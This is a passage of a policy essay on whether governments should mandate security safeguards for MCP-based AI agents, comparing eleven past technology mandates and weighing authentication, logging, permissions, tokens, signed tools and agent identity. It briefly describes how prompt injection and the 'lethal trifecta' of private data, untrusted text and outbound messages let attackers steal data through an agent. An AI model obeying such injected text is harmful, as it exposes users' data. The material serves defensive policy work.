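ICLE prefers technical standards to prescriptive mandates. Its comments to NIST on monitoring apply directly to activity logs. A hospital whose agent processes insurance claims needs detailed logs to detect prompt injection, but those logs may contain health information that privacy law tells it to minimise. The FTC has penalised Rite Aid for using AI surveillance without reasonable safeguards and ordered Drizly to delete data it no longer needed. ICLE argues that uncertainty about how much to log leads companies to record too little. It wants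 NIST to define which records are needed for security, how long to keep them and who may see them.

This is a good proposal, and a government that planned to require logs would need those definitions anyway. But clearer guidance would not change companies' incentive to ignore losses that fall on other people. ICLE relies on the Gordon–Loeb model, in which a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss on security. Suppose the expected loss from a leak is $100,000 for a hospital and another $400,000 for its patients. The hospital would spend no more than $37,000 to protect itself, but spending up to $185,000 could be worthwhile if the patients' losses were counted too. Removing every legal doubt would move the hospital's spending closer to $37,000 but not above it.

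ICLE also observes that companies tend to collect the records a law requires and neglect others that would be more useful for security. ICLE presents this as a drawback of the present rules, but it is also fairly good evidence that a mandate would get companies to keep useful security logs, provided it specified the right ones.

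## What made late mandates work or fail

A law on agent protocols would need a rule, a date and someone able to enforce it. Earlier mandates differed in all three, and comparing them suggests which choices mattered.

### Eleven mandates compared

The table counts years from the order. "Broad compliance" means that most of the equipment or organisations the rule covered had complied.

| Case | Installed base | Kind of mandate | Lead time | Control point | Who paid | Years to broad compliance | Did safety improve? |
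|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPANET to TCP/IP (1981) | About 200 addresses | Replacement, retrofit | 14 months | The network's switches | Host sites | Under 2 | No, it added no security |
| GOSIP purchasing rule (1988) | TCP/IP users worldwide | Replacement, new purchases | 2 years | Agency purchasing, with waivers | Agencies | Never | Not a safety rule |
| Digital tuners (2002) | 267 million sets | Add-on, new only | 2 to 5 years | Set makers | Buyers of new sets | 5, for new sets | Not directly |
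| Analogue switch-off (2006) | 81 million sets on antennas | Replacement, retrofit by converter | 3 years | Broadcasters' licences | Taxpayers and viewers | 3.3 | It freed channels for emergency radio |
| Catalytic converters (1970) | 90 million cars | Add-on, new only | 4 years | Carmakers and refiners | Car buyers | 10 to 20 | Yes |
| Oakland port trucks (2007) | One port's trucks | Add-on, then replacement | 2 years | Port gates | Owners, with grants | About 6 | Yes |
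| Mobile number portability (1996) | 160 million subscriptions by 2003 | Add-on, retrofit | 3 years, extended to 7 | Carriers | Carriers and customers | 7 | Not a safety rule |
| Caller authentication (2020) | The whole phone network | Add-on, retrofit | 15 months, more for some | Carriers | Carriers | Not after 6 | Little clear effect |
| HTTPS on federal sites (2015) | Over 1,000 domains | Add-on, retrofit | 18 months | The White House budget office | Agencies | More than 2 | Yes, on those sites |
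| Aircraft transmitters (2010) | Over 100,000 aircraft | Add-on, retrofit | Almost 10 years | Access to airspace | Owners, with some rebates | 10 | Better tracking |
| Car-to-car radios (proposed 2017) | The national car fleet | Add-on, new only | 2 years, then a phase-in | Carmakers | Car buyers | Never | No |

These eleven cases are more useful for finding exceptions than for estimating how likely a late mandate is to work, because they were hand-picked. They are American and well documented, and some are included because they are famous successes or failures. Mandates that officials dropped as hopeless left few records, and so did small rules that worked without controversy. Eleven cases are also too few to separate the four explanations, because a rule with a strong control point often had a long lead time or a subsidy as well.

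### Additions and replacements

Six of the eight add-ons reached broad compliance, compared with two of the three replacements. These rates barely differ, but evidence from outside the table slightly favours add-ons. Thaler (2017), in the Internet Architecture Board document *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, describes several governments' attempts to speed the move from IPv4 to IPv6. Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, and South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives. Few of these measures had much effect on IPv6 use.

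The two successful replacements finished when somebody switched off the old system. Under GOSIP, TCP/IP kept running, so agencies could buy the new protocols and not use them.

The two unsuccessful add-ons, signed calls and car radio messages, are useful only if the other end can read them. A catalyst cleans a car's exhaust whatever other drivers do, and a website that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors at once. Thaler argues more generally that a transition is easiest when an organisation benefits from changing even if nobody else does. That independent benefit seems to matter more than whether a mandate is an add-on, though the pattern comes from the same few cases it is meant to explain.

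Number portability doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Carriers had to cooperate, and nobody switched off the old network. But a carrier without the right equipment could pay another to look up ported numbers for it, so one slow company did not hold up the rest.

An add-on can also be widely adopted and still protect few people until someone refuses the old version. While both versions work, an attacker can choose the weaker one or, as Thaler warns, pretend not to understand the stronger one. Robocallers can similarly send calls over old links that drop the signature.

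### Control points and the size of the installed base

A small installed base makes a mandate cheaper to comply with, but it does not predict success very well. The mandates for digital tuners and mobile number portability both succeeded despite huge installed bases, while most federal agencies missed the deadline for the far smaller job of signing their .gov domain names. The big successes involved a manageable number of regulated companies.

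Control points also explain why aircraft owners paid thousands of dollars each to keep their access to busy airspace, while California drivers resisted a $35 device.

This pattern also has exceptions. NHTSA needed to regulate only a few dozen carmakers but never finished its rule. The .gov names all belonged to the government itself. Phone carriers are an obvious control point for robocalls, but one careless carrier is enough to let the calls through. A control point is most useful when the harm has to pass through it and somebody is prepared to block it there.

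The number of developers and users matters more when the change is a replacement. Thaler attributes the success of HTTP/1.0, which substantially changed the web's original protocol, mostly to how few there were at the time. ARPANET's managers also had few developers and users to deal with.

Control points can also spread a change without a mandate. Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) lets a router warn computers about a congested link instead of discarding their data. It crashed some home routers in the early 2000s, and adoption stalled. Linux and Windows servers later began using ECN by default when a visitor's computer requested it, but did not request it themselves. According to Thaler, support among the million most popular websites rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 65% in late 2014.

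The makers of MCP's main software development kits could do the same with a new safeguard. New servers would support it by default, and clients could start requiring it once most servers were ready.

### When turnover can replace a retrofit

A government can sometimes avoid ordering retrofits by waiting for old equipment to wear out. This worked for catalytic converters because each new car with one reduced pollution even while older cars were still in use. Cars on the road are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to an environmental law professor writing in Live Science, though that took half a century of stricter limits as well as new cars.

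Waiting for people to replace old equipment was much less useful where old and new equipment had to work together. Car-to-car radios would have done little for years, and Americans did not replace their televisions fast enough for the planned analog switch-off. Even for trucks, where each cleaner vehicle reduces pollution on its own, the Port of Oakland's retrofits worked much faster than ordinary replacement would have.

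Public MCP servers seem to turn over much faster than any of these. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 projects with servers on a popular hosting platform every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, mainly because of errors that the paper attributes to incompatible software changes. If that continued, only about a fifth of the servers that worked at the start would still work a year later.

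Padilla found even faster turnover. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one July scan, 41.6% were missing from the next scan three days later. Hardly any servers would survive a month at that rate, so the figure probably includes temporary outages and short-lived experiments. Nine of the missing servers had critical flaws in the earlier scan, and their operators had either fixed the servers or taken them down.

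A rule that applied only to new servers might therefore cover most public servers within a year or two. But the servers that disappear are probably the least important. A hospital's connection to its patient records is likely to last for years, and neither study could include servers inside private networks.

### Complements and converters

Nearly every late mandate that worked depended on another product that was ready before the deadline. Catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol, aircraft transmitters needed ground stations, and ARPANET needed relays between hosts using the old and new protocols.

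The television switch-off needed converter boxes because up to 35% of households had at least one set without cable or satellite, according to GAO's *Digital Television Transition*. Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television* dates the first coupons to help pay for the boxes to 1 January 2008, 13 months before the original switch-off date. GAO's *Ensuring an Effective Transition to Digital TV* reports that two days before the final switch-off in June 2009, a coupon still took about nine business days to process and mail, so a family that applied that week could lose its picture before the coupon arrived.

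The mandates that failed usually lacked something the standard needed to work. OSI had no way to route traffic between separately run networks when the purchasing rule took effect, and call signatures could not pass through older phone equipment. Car-to-car radios needed other cars with radios, which no government could supply in advance.

A complement is not always enough, and a converter can even delay the replacement of an old standard. IPv6 had a plan for coexistence with IPv4 within a year of its specification, but equipment that let many computers share one IPv4 address then kept IPv4 in use longer. According to Thaler, the Internet Architecture Board wanted such fixes to come with an exit plan. Television converters did not have this problem, because they could not bring back the analogue signal. MCP clients that support both the old and new versions are more like the IPv4 equipment,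 because they keep old servers useful and their makers have announced no common date for ending that support.

### Announcing a rule now or imposing it later

Announcing a mandate early lets people build new products to meet it, but the government may choose the wrong rule. A simple calculation shows how to weigh that benefit against that risk. All its figures, including the costs and the chances of error, are invented.

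There are 70,000 servers now. Making an existing server comply costs $2,000, while building a compliant one adds $200. If the rule proves wrong, everyone has to spend the same amount again. The government has two options:

- It announces the rule now, to take effect in 12 months, with a 40% chance of error.
- It spends the year learning and then imposes the rule without notice, with a 15% chance of error.

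If the number of servers doubles during the year, the early announcement means 70,000 retrofits ($140 million) and 70,000 compliant new servers ($14 million). The total is $154 million, or about $216 million when multiplied by 1.4 to allow for errors. Without notice, all 140,000 servers need retrofits, which cost $280 million, or $322 million after allowing for the lower chance of error.

| Growth in servers over the year | Announce now | Impose without notice in 12 months |
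|---|---|---|
| 100% | $216 million | $322 million |
| 10% | $198 million | $177 million |

Whether to wait depends on growth, because the announcement saves $1,800 on every server built during the year. That comes to $126 million for 70,000 new servers but only about $13 million for 7,000. Waiting reduces the chance of paying twice by 25 percentage points, which is worth $35 million to $39 million in either case, so waiting is better only with the smaller number of new servers.

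Announcing now is cheaper if at least a fifth of the servers running at the end of the year are new. This can happen without much growth. If half of the original servers close but the total still rises by 10%, announcing now costs about $110 million, compared with $177 million for waiting. The fast turnover that Liu and colleagues observed therefore favours an early announcement.

GitHub data point the same way. Almost half of the projects that Chidambaram and colleagues counted in June 2026 had started that year. The number of new projects fell by about 15% a month after March, but the researchers think this is probably because the newest ones had not yet attracted enough activity to be counted. The count covers projects rather than running servers, but the share of new ones is far above a fifth.

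Neither rule binds anyone before month 12, so the example treats the harm until then as equal. In practice, an announcement would probably lead some developers to secure their new servers early. A bigger omission is the harm after month 12. A government that chooses early is more likely to choose a wrong rule, which may protect people poorly until the government corrects it. The example also assumes that developers believe the announcement, which is less likely if the government has postponed similar rules before.

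The government can do better than either option with an early rule that requires servers to identify their callers but doesn't name a method. Suppose this lowers the chance of error from 40% to 15%. Announcing the rule now would then cost about $177 million if the number of servers doubles and $163 million if it grows by 10%, less than waiting in both cases.

### Which agent safeguards can wait

The five requirements proposed for agents differ in how much is lost by waiting and in how ready they are. Permissions have two rows in this table because limiting what a token can do is easier than protecting it from theft. Human approval is another candidate.

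| Safeguard | Cost of adding it later | Ready to mandate in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Server authentication | Low for each server | Yes, if the method stays open |
| Activity logs | Low, but lost records stay lost | Basic logs, yes |
| Limited permissions | Low for each server | Yes for single servers, no for combinations |
| Revocable, theft-resistant tokens | Growing | Partly |
| Verified tool software | Growing quickly | Signatures soon, certification no |
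| Agent identity | Growing quickly | No |
| Human approval | Uncertain | No |

**Server authentication** can still be mandated late because an operator can add it without waiting for anyone else. But regulators would learn little more by waiting, and open servers do harm in the meantime. The exposed customer database that Zhou and colleagues found held more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Compliance would take some work, since developers spend most of their integration time on authorization, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog. A rule could start with servers that handle personal data and exempt public ones such as the weather server.

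**Activity logs** are similar, because each company can keep its own. Following one request through several companies' systems requires shared labels, and MCP's July revision standardized their names. According to the release candidate post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a single trace can now follow a tool call from the user's application to the server and any services it calls. A government could require basic logs now and add shared tracing once it has decided who may see the records and for how long.

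**Limited permissions** are ready to mandate in their simplest form. A rule could prohibit giving an agent sent to read a calendar permission to delete it. Combinations of tools are harder to regulate. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounter untrusted text and send messages out. Together, these tools let an attacker steal data, even though each may be harmless alone.

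Server developers can already label their own tools as read-only or destructive. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) advises developers not to rely on these labels for guarantees and to use network controls or sandboxing (running a program in isolation) instead. Requiring labels would repeat a weakness of caller authentication, in which carriers grade their own customers. Few people use voluntary limits, either. For example, only about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

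**Revocable tokens** become harder to add as more clients and servers depend on the existing ones. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) would make a stolen token useless without a secret key that the client keeps. Both the client and the server have to support it, and MCP's maintainers are still finishing their specification for it. Zhou and colleagues also found that 68% of the 119 servers they tested connected to another service on the user's behalf. Cancelling the agent's access to such a server may leave the server's access to the other service intact.

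Requiring **verified tool software** becomes more disruptive the longer it is postponed. A client cannot safely accept unverified programs alongside verified ones, so a later rule would cut off every server published without a signature. But signatures alone would not have stopped the harmful change to the Postmark server, because its own developer made it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature covers everything in a package, including any hidden code or compromised components.

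*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes a stricter check. A server would publish a statement about who had verified it and how thoroughly, and the user's application would check that statement before connecting. The application would also refuse any tool missing from its approved list. The proposal works with several systems for deciding whose signatures to trust, so a government would still have to settle who may certify servers. The government could start by requiring signed releases and a public record of changes to tools, which would be useful under any of these systems.

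**Agent identity** is the hardest case because it needs many organisations to change and nobody has finished the standard. MCP's authorization is still designed for a person to approve access in a browser. The November roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026) assigns the problem to a working group that is still forming, and moves the next version of the specification from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. NIST is also at an early stage. Its concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a November talk.

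A law that required a particular identity system now would probably have to change. But waiting without preparing could repeat the problem with aircraft broadcasts, whose short messages left no room for signatures. MCP now has a formal system of optional extensions, which clients and servers can adopt separately from the main specification. A government could ask for an identity extension to be ready and tested before deciding whether to require it. Thaler warns that developers often ignore extension features until someone needs them and then find that they do not work, so real agents would have to start using the identity extension early.

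Human approval is not ready for a mandate either. Servers still have no standard way to check whether a person or another program pressed "allow". The roadmap mentions a way to detect whether a person is present, but only as a topic under discussion.

### Cheap updates and abandoned servers

The older cases are a poor guide to the cost of retrofitting software, because fitting a filter to a truck takes parts and a mechanic, while the maker of a software kit can publish a fix for thousands of servers in an afternoon. Coding agents can do much of the remaining work. A retrofit could therefore cost far less than the hypothetical $2,000, which would weaken the case for announcing a rule before the government has decided what to require.

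Updating a server can still disrupt the agents that use it. Liu and colleagues used language models to make realistic changes to the tools on 123 servers, then gave agents the same tasks as before. GPT-5.4 completed 13.7% less of its tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 14.4% less. Newer models may handle such changes better. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, so a security rule that doesn't change the tools should be less disruptive.

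Financial incentives will not get an abandoned server updated, because nobody is there to install the fix. Regulators may also be unable to trace its owner to impose a fine, as they could with a registered car. Some abandoned servers stop working on their own, but others may run for years on cheap hosting accounts and still have access to somebody's data.

Clients could refuse to connect to these servers, as the port turned away old trucks. Blocking many of the servers would do little harm. Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 MCP-related projects on GitHub but filtered out more than three quarters, mostly for having fewer than three stars, three contributors and 50 code changes. A client maker would need to warn the people who still used a server before blocking it. An attacker who found the blocked server could still connect with other software, so the hosting company might have to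 shut it down.
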